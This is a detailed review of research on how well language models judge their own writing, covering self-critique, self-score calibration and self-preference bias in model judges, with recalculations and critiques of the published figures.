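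On summaries, models of every size did better at detection than at critique, and the gap did not shrink as models improved. This was true even though a person threw out the invalid criticisms, which gave critique an advantage. But the gap doesn't prove that the model detected specific flaws and left them out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues point out that it may have learned that summaries in a certain style are often flawed, which would help it detect bad summaries without identifying what was wrong with them. The gap also depended on the task. Detection did better than critique on a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

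Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though there was less to criticise in them. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest. Larger models still did better when the researchers counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw. But the best model's criticisms were helpful much less often than those written by people.

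The human ratings in this study were unreliable. Without help, people found a flaw in 54% of the best model's summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. When they were shown the model's criticisms, they found flaws in 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. When other people had planted a flaw in a summary, readers found it 27% of the time without the criticisms and 45% of the time with them. Scoring a model against these ratings would have penalized it for finding a flaw that the readers had missed.

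Large models also improved on their first drafts by using their own criticisms to revise them, while small models' revisions made little difference. A criticism helped more than asking for a better version only if the model wrote several criticisms and picked the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the one with the lowest flaw score worked about as well and took a similar amount of computing. So part of the gain from self-critique came from having more attempts to choose from.

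### Deciding which summaries to keep

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues at Google, 2023) tested whether a model's judgments of its own text can show when to withhold it. PaLM 2 wrote four summaries for each of 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, where summaries are usually a sentence or two. The model then judged its summaries in several ways, including choosing the best of the four, labeled A to D, and answering whether a single summary was "concise and comprehensive". The probability of "yes" became that summary's score.

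A hybrid method used the multiple-choice question to pick a summary and the yes-or-no question to score it. The researchers also tried adding "none of the above" to the options and subtracting the probability of that answer from the score, so a summary scored lower if the model was likely to reject all four.

| Method | Chosen summary is good | Good outranks bad, across posts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 65.8% | 49.8% |
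| The same, adjusted for length | 69.4% | 53.2% |
| Choice among the options | 70.2% | 46.7% |
| Yes or no, one summary alone | 68.7% | 52.3% |
| Yes or no, with the other summaries shown | 70.2% | 55.2% |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 70.8% | 52.1% |

The first two rows are baselines that use only the probability the model gave to the text as it wrote it, without any self-evaluation. The last column measures whether the model can withhold its bad summaries. It shows how often a good chosen summary scored higher than a bad one written for a different post, and guessing would give 50%.

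Ren and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation improves both measures. It clearly beats the unadjusted baseline, but the length-adjusted baseline comes within 1.4 points of the best result for choosing a summary and within two points of the best result for comparing summaries across posts. With 1,000 posts, differences that small could be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of short factual questions, the hybrid method with "none of the above" ranked good answers above bad ones 75% of the time, against 50% for the length-adjusted baseline. The model was apparently far better at recognising its false answers than its poor summaries.

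Noisy labels may explain some of this difference. A second model labelled the summaries as good or bad, and it predicted human ratings correctly only 71% of the time, while the one used for TruthfulQA was right 90% to 95% of the time. The summary labels may also have depended on something other than concision and coverage. Both problems would move the figures in the last column towards 50%, so the model may have had more information about the quality of its summaries than the table shows.

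Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested several open and commercial models and found that they were not reliably better at telling their own good answers from bad ones than at producing a good answer. This counts against the assumption that a model can always improve by judging its own work. It is consistent with the gaps that Saunders and colleagues found, since models can have some ability to judge their own answers that is still too weak to rely on.

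### Scoring a summary and then revising it

*LLM-ReSum*, from April 2026, uses self-evaluation to improve summaries. A language model summarises a document, and a model then scores the summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a short reason for each score. Whenever any score is below 4, the reasons go into a new prompt for a better version, up to a limit of three revisions. The paper does not name the model that wrote the summaries, so the same model may not have done both the writing and the scoring.

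The loop revises a summary until its scores reach 4, but few summaries needed revision. Initial scores averaged between 4.07 and 4.72, depending on the dataset and the quality being scored, and revision raised the averages by 0.5% at most. The paper's larger gains, of up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage, come from the few summaries with a low initial score. Those gains are measured with the same scores the loop uses to decide when to stop, so some of the rise is built into the method. The groups of low-scoring summaries also look very small. For three of the five datasets, every published average could come from only two or three summaries.

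The human ratings are more informative but hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Raters compared the first and final versions of summaries for 90 randomly chosen documents and preferred the final one overall in 89% of cases. They preferred it for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in only 46%. (The methods section describes three raters, but the results table lists 29.) If the loop had left most summaries unchanged, most of these pairs would have been identical, so the summaries that raters saw were probably revised regardless of their scores.

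In that case, the human judgments suggest that the self-scores were too generous. A model had rated most first drafts "good" or better, yet people nearly always found the revised version more complete. Length may have influenced their judgments, since adding missing points usually makes a text longer, and the paper doesn't compare the lengths.

The same paper also tested longer sources. On government reports, combinations of several model judges had almost no correlation with experts' ratings of coverage (0.02 at most). The paper gives the reports' average length as 27,631 words, but its lengths appear to be in characters, because it lists SummEval's news summaries, which are only a few sentences long, at an average of 343 words. If so, the reports average closer to 4,500 words, and the judges failed on much shorter documents than the reported length suggests.

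### Predicting a judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that a model can largely predict how a judge will score its answers before being trained to, and that a little training brings the ability out. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained only to continue text. After each answer, the model wrote scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and GPT-5.4 scored the answer on the same qualities. The answers were chatbot replies of up to 8,192 tokens, though the ones printed in the paper are under 100 words.

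Training alternated between two phases. In the first, the model earned a reward for good answers and for accurate predictions:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × calibration

quality = (helpfulness + correctness + coherence) ÷ 27

calibration = (1 − average error ÷ 9)²

GPT-5.4's scores measure quality, and the average error is the distance between the model's scores and GPT-5.4's, averaged over all five qualities. If the model's scores were missing or unreadable, the reward was −1.

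One printed answer from before training wrongly described the AK-47 as a rifle with its magazine behind the trigger. The model gave itself scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and GPT-5.4 gave it 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The average error is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4, so calibration is 0.39. Quality is 11 ÷ 27 = 0.41, and the reward would be 0.40.

In the second phase, the researchers took answers from the first phase, replaced the model's scores with GPT-5.4's, and trained the model to write those scores. They trained it only on the score tokens, so it learned to predict scores without learning to imitate the answers. Because most answers got middling scores, they picked examples from across the range.

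The table shows calibration before and after 15 rounds of both phases. The average errors are approximations calculated from the calibration figures.

| Benchmark | Calibration before | Calibration after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.746 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.609 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

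The training used only 160 different prompts, but the model wrote eight answers to each prompt in every round. GPT-5.4 would have had to score about 19,000 answers over the 15 rounds.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe the untrained model's calibration as well above random guessing, but they don't report the result of guessing the same score every time, which is a much harder baseline to beat. If GPT-5.4's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, random guesses would have a calibration of about 0.4, while guessing 5 every time would give at least 0.52. That is higher than the untrained model's result on Arena-Hard and WildBench. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 8, the constant guess would reach about 0.605, almost the same as the trained model's result. They don't publish the real spread, but if the scores cluster in the middle, a constant guess would do even better.

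The untrained model's results are also what we would expect from a model that rates itself highly regardless of the quality of its answers. In both examples printed in the paper, it gave itself 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while GPT-5.4 gave it 2 or less for helpfulness and correctness. A model that always rates itself highly looks accurate when its answers are good. The untrained model's calibration was highest on AlpacaEval, where GPT-5.4's quality scores averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.56 on the other two benchmarks. So the evidence that self-evaluation was "already there" is weak.

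The evidence for the trained model is better. It predicted low, middling and high scores about equally well, whereas a constant guess would be accurate for only one score. Its calibration also improved when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the scores instead of GPT-5.4. On WildBench, it rose from 0.430 to 0.564 with Claude's scores and from 0.524 to 0.620 with Gemini's. The model therefore learned something that several judges have in common, which could be an understanding of quality or just a sense of which prompts are difficult. The paper reports no correlation between the two sets of scores and no test of choosing among answers to the same prompt, either of which would help distinguish these possibilities.

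Most of the improvement on the two harder benchmarks came from training on the score tokens. That training alone brought calibration on WildBench to 0.601. The model may mainly have learned to stop giving itself 8s, which would correct the overall level of its scores without improving how well it ranks its own responses.

Every score in the study came from a model. If GPT-5.4 overrates confident prose, a model that learns to predict GPT-5.4's scores will learn to overrate such prose too.

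### Choosing among its own stories

A test in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measures only how well models rank their own short stories. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote several stories per prompt and compared them in pairs. The researchers kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared these winners with stories that the same Qwen3 model had written in a single attempt.

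The stories the model picked beat single attempts more than half the time, even when it chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was always larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. Saunders and colleagues had measured the same gap between writing and detection four years earlier, with much the same result, but story writing, unlike their task, has no source text to check against.

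GPT-5.2 judged which stories were better, so the Qwen models may just have similar preferences. Some indirect evidence suggests that people share those preferences. When Motwani and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model's own comparisons as a training reward, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. However, the researchers supplied the criteria for those comparisons, so the model didn't have to work out what makes a story good.

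### Long reports that experts also scored

Few published studies have both a model and experts score text of 1,000 words or more that the model wrote. The closest is *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional reports. Specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks like those they might give a junior colleague, with 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria for each. Three models, o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, wrote a report for every task, and the specialists marked which criteria each report met. The researchers later tested over 40 models, including the three that wrote the reports, as judges on half of the data.

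The reports are shorter than you might expect from the tasks. In a later run of the same tasks, o3's reports averaged 4,158 characters (very roughly 650 words) and Grok 4's averaged 5,380 (very roughly 850 words).

Each figure in the table is the percentage of criteria the judge marked as met minus the percentage the specialists marked as met. Bold figures are for models judging their own reports.

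| Judge | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low reasoning effort | **+3.8** | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| o3, medium effort | **+3.0** | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| o3, high effort | **+2.0** | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | **−9.3** | −8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | **+1.8** |

The scores are much closer to the experts' than those in *Agent Laboratory*, where the reviewer's average was 2.3 points too high on a ten-point scale. The criteria probably explain much of this, because a judge deciding whether a report mentions a particular risk has less room to be generous than one deciding how good the report is. The specialists had also already worked out what a good report should contain, which a model judging its own draft would normally have to do itself.

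DeepSeek R1 was 9.3 points too harsh on its own reports, but it was about as harsh on other models' reports. o3's excess on its own reports shrank with more reasoning effort. Each figure is based on roughly 1,200 verdicts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The figures are also net, so a criterion wrongly marked as met cancels out one wrongly marked as unmet. Wang, Jung and colleagues don't report whether a model ranked its own reports in the same order as the specialists did.

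Other comparisons with experts involve long or professional work but only partly concern self-evaluation. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real work tasks, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader's scores correlated less well with the experts' on work by capable OpenAI models. This could be bias towards models from the same company, but strong models' work is also harder to tell from a professional's, and the experts too agreed with each other most often on weak models' work.

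In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. This is encouraging for judgments of long text, but the test had only ten pairs, and the margin of error for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%. For university-level mathematical proofs, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges showed little or no favouritism towards their own model family once it took the experts' scores into account.

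### Ranking and level

The studies agree that models can usually rank their own short texts somewhat better than chance, and that larger models do it better. Careful measurements show only a small advantage over chance, and it almost disappeared when PaLM 2 compared summaries of different posts. None of these studies tested a model's ranking of its own report drafts against expert judgments.

How high or low models score their own text is less predictable. The untrained Qwen model gave bad answers an 8, and the scores in *LLM-ReSum* were so high that almost nothing was marked for revision. With the specialists' criteria, o3 and Grok 4 were slightly generous and DeepSeek R1 was harsh. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the instructions, so a correction for one judge may not suit another.

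Recent models can also be far too harsh. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) includes a check in which seven models gave 56 student projects marks out of 100. The models were grading other people's work, not their own, but the results show that the model that ranks projects best can still mark them far too low. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks, 0.74, but its marks were 41 points too low on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points too low, but its correlation was the lowest, at 0.46.

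GPT-6 Sol's marks were on average 48.1 points lower than the teaching assistant's. Its average absolute error was also 48.1 points, so it never marked a project higher than the teaching assistant did. Some of this difference may be because the models had a slightly different rubric and no record of whether the students' code ran. An error this consistent is easy to detect with a small set of expert marks, and adding a constant to the model's marks would remove much of it. Adding a constant would help Haiku much less, because its marks were only 6 points too low on average but its average absolute error was 14 points.

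## Telling favouritism from a correct judgment of quality

Suppose a model compares its own reports with a rival's and picks its own in 70 of 100 pairs. If experts prefer the same 70 reports, the model is a good judge. If they prefer its reports in only 40 pairs, the model picks its own too often, but favouritism may not be the reason. The model may be bad at comparing reports, and would then have picked a third writer's weak reports just as often. Its choices alone don't show which case applies, and much of what looked like favouritism in 2024 now has another explanation.

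### Recognising its own summaries

The best-known early evidence comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now obsolete. The models summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Their XSum summaries were single sentences of at most 30 words, and their CNN/DailyMail summaries were three or four short lines. Each model then saw its own summaries paired with summaries by another model or a person. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own.

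GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it saw only one summary at a time, it nearly always denied having written it, even when it had.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both passed 90% accuracy with 500 training articles. As a model became better at recognising its summaries, its preference for them increased roughly linearly.

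Recognition may not be the cause of the preference, however. Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated control tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The results fell on the same line, which they took as support for their explanation. But if training a model to compare vowel counts changes recognition and preference together, something else may be causing both changes. It could be confidence, since recognition training made the models' choices more extreme, and that alone could push both scores further from 0.5.

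Another test labelled two summaries with their sources, either correctly or with the labels swapped. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. A label can therefore change a verdict, but the test doesn't show that a model recognises its own unlabelled text and rates it higher for that reason.

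Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in their study, which is that they didn't measure which summaries were better. They offer indirect evidence of bias instead. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.70 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.55 against GPT-4's. The two add up to 1.25 instead of 1, so the models can't both be right. But GPT-4 could be exactly right, with the whole excess of 0.25 coming from GPT-3.5, or the reverse.

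### Tasks with a known answer

A rule can settle which answer is better if the task has a correct one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two shares:

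legitimate share = pairs where the model picked its own right answer ÷ all pairs where it picked its own answer

harmful share = pairs where the model picked its own wrong answer ÷ all pairs where its own answer was wrong

On the maths problems, the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful share of 86%. Both can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model's answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in 90 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Its legitimate share is then 90 ÷ 94 = 96%, and its harmful share is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%.

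Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. The preferred answers were mostly better, but this doesn't show that the models judged well. A model that always picked itself, without reading either answer, would have a legitimate share equal to the share of pairs it had won. The published figures imply that Qwen2.5-72B was right in roughly 96% of these maths pairs, so always picking itself would have given almost the same result. The same problem affects the finding that better problem-solvers are better judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), because a model that always picked itself would also score higher as a judge the more often its own answers were right.

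The harmful share is more informative, and it tended to rise with ability, most clearly on the maths and multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer in 73% of the multiple-choice cases. These figures depend partly on how researchers calculate the verdict. A later repeat of the experiment averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its choices, and the same model's share was 54% on maths and 62% on multiple choice.

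Even a high harmful share doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that repeats its mistake when judging would prefer the same wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### A panel of other models

Most writing has no answer key. For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They treated its majority vote as the "gold" judgment of which answer was better. Their measure is

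excess = share of pairs where the model picks its own answer − share where the panel picks that answer

They took 500 items from each of three datasets: everyday requests to a chatbot (AlpacaEval), factual questions (TruthfulQA) and passages to translate from German.

An outside standard is necessary to tell which model favours its own answers. On AlpacaEval, the panel preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 54.5% of pairs. Qwen preferred them in 52.3% and Llama in 50.0%, so relative to the panel, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed to overrate itself, because it preferred its own answers more often than Llama preferred them. With 500 questions, gaps this small could also be chance.

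The panel is a weak standard for small gaps. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel agreed with them on 74% (kappa about 0.43). The overall win rates were closer (66% and 63% for the same model) because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Disagreements would not cancel if all three panel members favoured one model's style, and a shared preference that shifted the win rate by a few points would be enough to reverse the result for Qwen.

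The study's clearest finding was that larger models were less biased. When Qwen models of different sizes compared their answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had an excess of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model had an excess of 2.1. But a judge that picks at random can also have a large excess. If the panel prefers a tiny model's answers 8% of the time, and the tiny model picks at random and so chooses its own answers half the time, its excess is 42 points without any favouritism.

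### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart.

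Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of equal answers by two other models, and the researchers counted how often it picked a preselected one both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

| Model | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
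|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The researchers considered a model a competent judge if it identified the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with very different scores, and seven models did not meet this standard. Of the 13 that did, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

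Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences in style and length, although Yang, Hu and colleagues write that it does. The preselected answer in a baseline pair is equally likely to be either of the two, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that favours bullet points and always uses them will often pick its own answers over plain ones. In the baseline pairs, the preselected answer has the bullet points only half the time, so the judge's preference cancels out there and appears in the result as self-preference. The baseline does correct for judges that choose only by the order of the answers.

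The result for LongCat-Flash-Chat is still meaningful, because a judge whose tastes match its own writing will overrate that writing. But its bias could come from a taste that other judges share. The study should already have the data to check this, since the other 19 models also compared answers LongCat wrote. If they picked LongCat's answers nearly as often as LongCat did, its bias would be a shared liking for that style.

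Answers counted as equal may also differ in quality, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, twice the width of the band. With such noisy scores, when a usually strong model's answer ties with a usually weak model's, the strong model's answer is probably better, so a strong model that judges fairly could seem to favour itself. The study found no clear correlation between a model's average quality and its bias, so this probably isn't the main explanation for the bias. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality and agreed with the scores on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of cases, most of which were deliberately chosen to be close.

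### Comparing one losing text with another

The most useful correction asks whether a judge favours its own losing text more than another model's losing text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, work it out one question at a time:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or a panel of other models.
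2. Ask the judge to compare the two answers in both orders, and average the probability that it gives its own. Suppose this is 0.60.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to the same rival.
4. Ask the judge to compare the third model's answer with the rival's. Suppose it gives the third model's answer 0.50.
5. Subtract. The judge backed its own losing answer by 0.10 more than someone else's.

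The average difference over all such questions measures favouritism. A statistical test then checks whether it is reliably above zero.

The method builds on a formula for the excess that earlier studies measured:

self-preference = average probability that the judge gives its own text

excess = self-preference − share of pairs in which its own text is truly better

The excess can be split into credit that the judge's worse texts didn't earn and credit that its better texts earned but didn't get:

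excess = (share lost × backing when its text lost) − (share won × (1 − backing when its text won))

Suppose a model compares 100 of its reports with a rival's. Its own report is truly better in 40 pairs. The average probability it gives to its own report being better is 0.9 in those pairs and 0.5 in the other 60.

| | Own report better (40 pairs) | Rival's report better (60 pairs) | All 100 pairs |
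|---|---|---|---|
| Model's backing for its own report | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Perfect judge's backing for that report | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Difference | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.26 |

Self-preference is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, so the excess is 0.66 − 0.4 = 0.26. The other formula, 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1, also gives 0.26. Studies that measured only this excess would have called the model biased.

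Now suppose the model also compares a third writer's losing reports with the same rival's, and gives them 0.42 on average, against 0.50 for its own losing reports. Only the difference of 0.08 is favouritism, and weak judging explains the other 84% of the 0.50. Over the 60 pairs that its own reports lost, favouritism adds the equivalent of about five wrong choices.

The researchers look only at losing texts because the overall excess can hide errors. If a judge picks at random and its own texts win half the time, its excess is zero, even though it chooses its own text in half the cases where that text is worse.

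### What remained after the correction

Roytburg and colleagues used 37,448 comparisons to repeat four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. Weak judging explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured on losing texts. The remaining self-preference was statistically significant in about half of the tests.

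The 89.6% figure matches the unweighted average of the 50 published results that don't involve news summaries. That average counts each test equally, however few questions it had, and treats a test as more than 100% explained if the judge backed its own losing answers less often than it backed other models' losing answers. Across those 50 tests, judges backed their own losing answers about 39% of the time on average, and about 5 of those 39 percentage points were specific to their own answers.

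That small average covers very different cases. The third column of figures below is the difference between the first two.

| Judge and task | Backing for its own losing text | Backing for others' losing texts | Favouritism | Losing texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chatbot requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
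| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chatbot requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSum summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The tiny Qwen model chose losing answers half the time, regardless of who wrote them. It was choosing at random, so the 41.7-point excess that made it look like the most biased judge in its family was not favouritism.

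The effect of size reverses, with favouritism increasing in the larger models. On the chatbot requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed no favouritism. Favouritism was 4.9 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 9.2 for 14 billion and 11.9 for 32 billion. Both studies used the same answers and the same panel. The larger models make fewer mistakes as judges, so their total excess is small, but more of what remains is specific to their own text. A developer who picks a larger judge to reduce self-preference will probably get more accurate judgments but may not get less favouritism.

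The results for GPT-4 count against the 2024 evidence, because they come from the same two news datasets and show the opposite of favouritism. But the third models in the comparison, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, were much newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, since two summaries can lose to the same rival by different margins. If so, a fair judge would have backed them more. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, so these results also depend on one model's judgments.

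Roytburg and colleagues checked for this kind of mismatch. A judge's win rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the average win rate of the models it was compared with, so the matching was roughly fair overall. The results changed little when they left out models from the judge's own family, or when they kept only the third models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The last check matters most because it holds the wrong answer constant and changes only which model gave it. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where "the same wrong answer" has a clear meaning, but much less well for essays.

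The correction could also remove too much. Models trained on similar data write in similar ways, so a judge that prefers its own text for its chatbot style will give other models' losing texts the same advantage. The method then detects no favouritism, which is correct only in the sense that the judge isn't favouring itself over other models. A human writer whose report is compared with the judge's own would still be at a disadvantage.

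### Models that underrate their own summaries

Some models seem to judge their own writing too harshly. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* presents MSumBench, a set of summaries of 150 documents, in English and Chinese. The documents range from news articles to government reports, but the English summaries average only 90 words. Four models scored their own and one another's summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Each model's measured bias was the average score it gave its own summaries minus the average the other three gave them.

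Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries by this measure, and Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own. But Llama may have underrated all the other summaries just as much.

A fair measure subtracts the model's general strictness:

favouritism = (own score − reference score, on its own texts) − (own score − reference score, on others' texts)

ProfBench, the set of professional reports that specialists marked, has the figures for this calculation. DeepSeek R1 scored its own reports 9.3 points too low and the other two writers' reports 10.2 points too low, so it favoured itself by 0.9 points. Grok 4 favoured itself by 0.2 points, and o3 by 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on its reasoning effort. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

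MSumBench could support the same calculation, because people also evaluated its summaries. But their judgments aren't fully independent, because before deciding, the annotators saw arguments and draft verdicts from Llama-3.1-70B, one of the four models under test.

### Cause, consequence and length

Researchers need an outside standard for which text is better, and a comparison with other writers' texts of similar quality, to tell whether a model is biased towards its own text, because a high rate of choosing that text is not evidence of bias. When they add both, most of the apparent favouritism disappears, but some models on some tasks still favour their own answers by around 20 points when those answers are worse.

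A model's favouritism can also vary from task to task. Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own losing answers on multiple-choice questions, slightly disfavoured them on maths, and disfavoured its own answers by 15 points in the equal-quality test. Evaluators therefore can't measure a model's bias on one kind of text and subtract the same figure from its scores on another.

The cause of any remaining favouritism is still uncertain. The linear relationship between recognition and preference suggested that models reward text because they recognise it. The story-ingredient test by Chae and colleagues gave judges no writing style to recognise, and self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabelled. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, models slightly disfavoured their own selections. So choosing content according to its own taste did not make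 a model favour the result. In ordinary text, the cause could be the model's style, recognition through that style, or a repeated mistake, and an experiment with lists of ingredients can't distinguish between these.

The cause matters less to someone who relies on a model to find faults in its own report. In the worked example, removing all favouritism would lower the model's backing for its losing reports from 0.50 to 0.42. It would still back the equivalent of 25 of its 60 worse reports, because it misjudges their quality. But in a ranking of competing models, even a difference of 0.08 could matter, since the favouritism helps only the model doing the judging.

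Nearly all of this evidence comes from short or checkable text: one-sentence summaries, multiple-choice answers, maths solutions, small programs and chatbot replies. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that their findings should extend to essays, because judging an essay includes checking facts and logic. This is plausible for false figures and broken arguments, but less convincing for coverage and organisation, where a model could do badly without making a specific mistake that it would repeat when judging.

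A long report also contains many more signs of who wrote it than a 30-word summary does, and a model judging it has many more chances to repeat its own misunderstandings. Either could make favouritism stronger. But the losing-text test requires experts to decide first which reports lost, and experts often disagree about long reports. None of these studies has tried the test on documents of several thousand words.

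## Reducing the bias and what remains of it

The right remedy for self-preference depends on what the verdict is for. A company that ranks five models by their reports wants fair scores, so it can ignore each model's verdict on its own work. A developer who wants to know whether a model detects the faults in its own reports needs that verdict, because it is what the developer is measuring. Replacing it with other models' scores would improve the ranking but leave the model just as likely to miss its own mistakes.

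### Separate criteria instead of an overall choice

Judging by separate yes-or-no criteria probably limited the judges' generosity on ProfBench, and it might also limit favouritism. The first study of self-preference in rubric-based judging appeared in April 2026. In it, 12 models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) each judged texts by all 12, marking criteria as met or unmet.

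The researchers used three benchmarks, none of which includes long reports. In IFEval, a program can check every criterion, such as whether a reply is entirely in lower case. In LiveCodeBench, the criteria are tests that a short computer program should pass. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria for medical chats.

A false pass is a criterion that the judge marks as met when the text doesn't meet it. The main measure is

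ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own text ÷ average false-pass rate on text by models from other families

A judge that is equally lenient on its own replies and those of other models has a ratio of 1. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, mostly by less than 0.2, and on LiveCodeBench ten did. So self-preference can persist even when the criteria are objective. On HealthBench, six judges were more lenient on their own replies, five were stricter and one was neutral.

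| Judge and benchmark | False passes, own text | False passes, other families | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | +13.0 |
| Qwen-235B, IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 | +18.3 |
| Gemma-4B, IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +2.9 |
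| Gemma-4B, HealthBench | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +7.7 |
| Llama Maverick, HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −7.1 |

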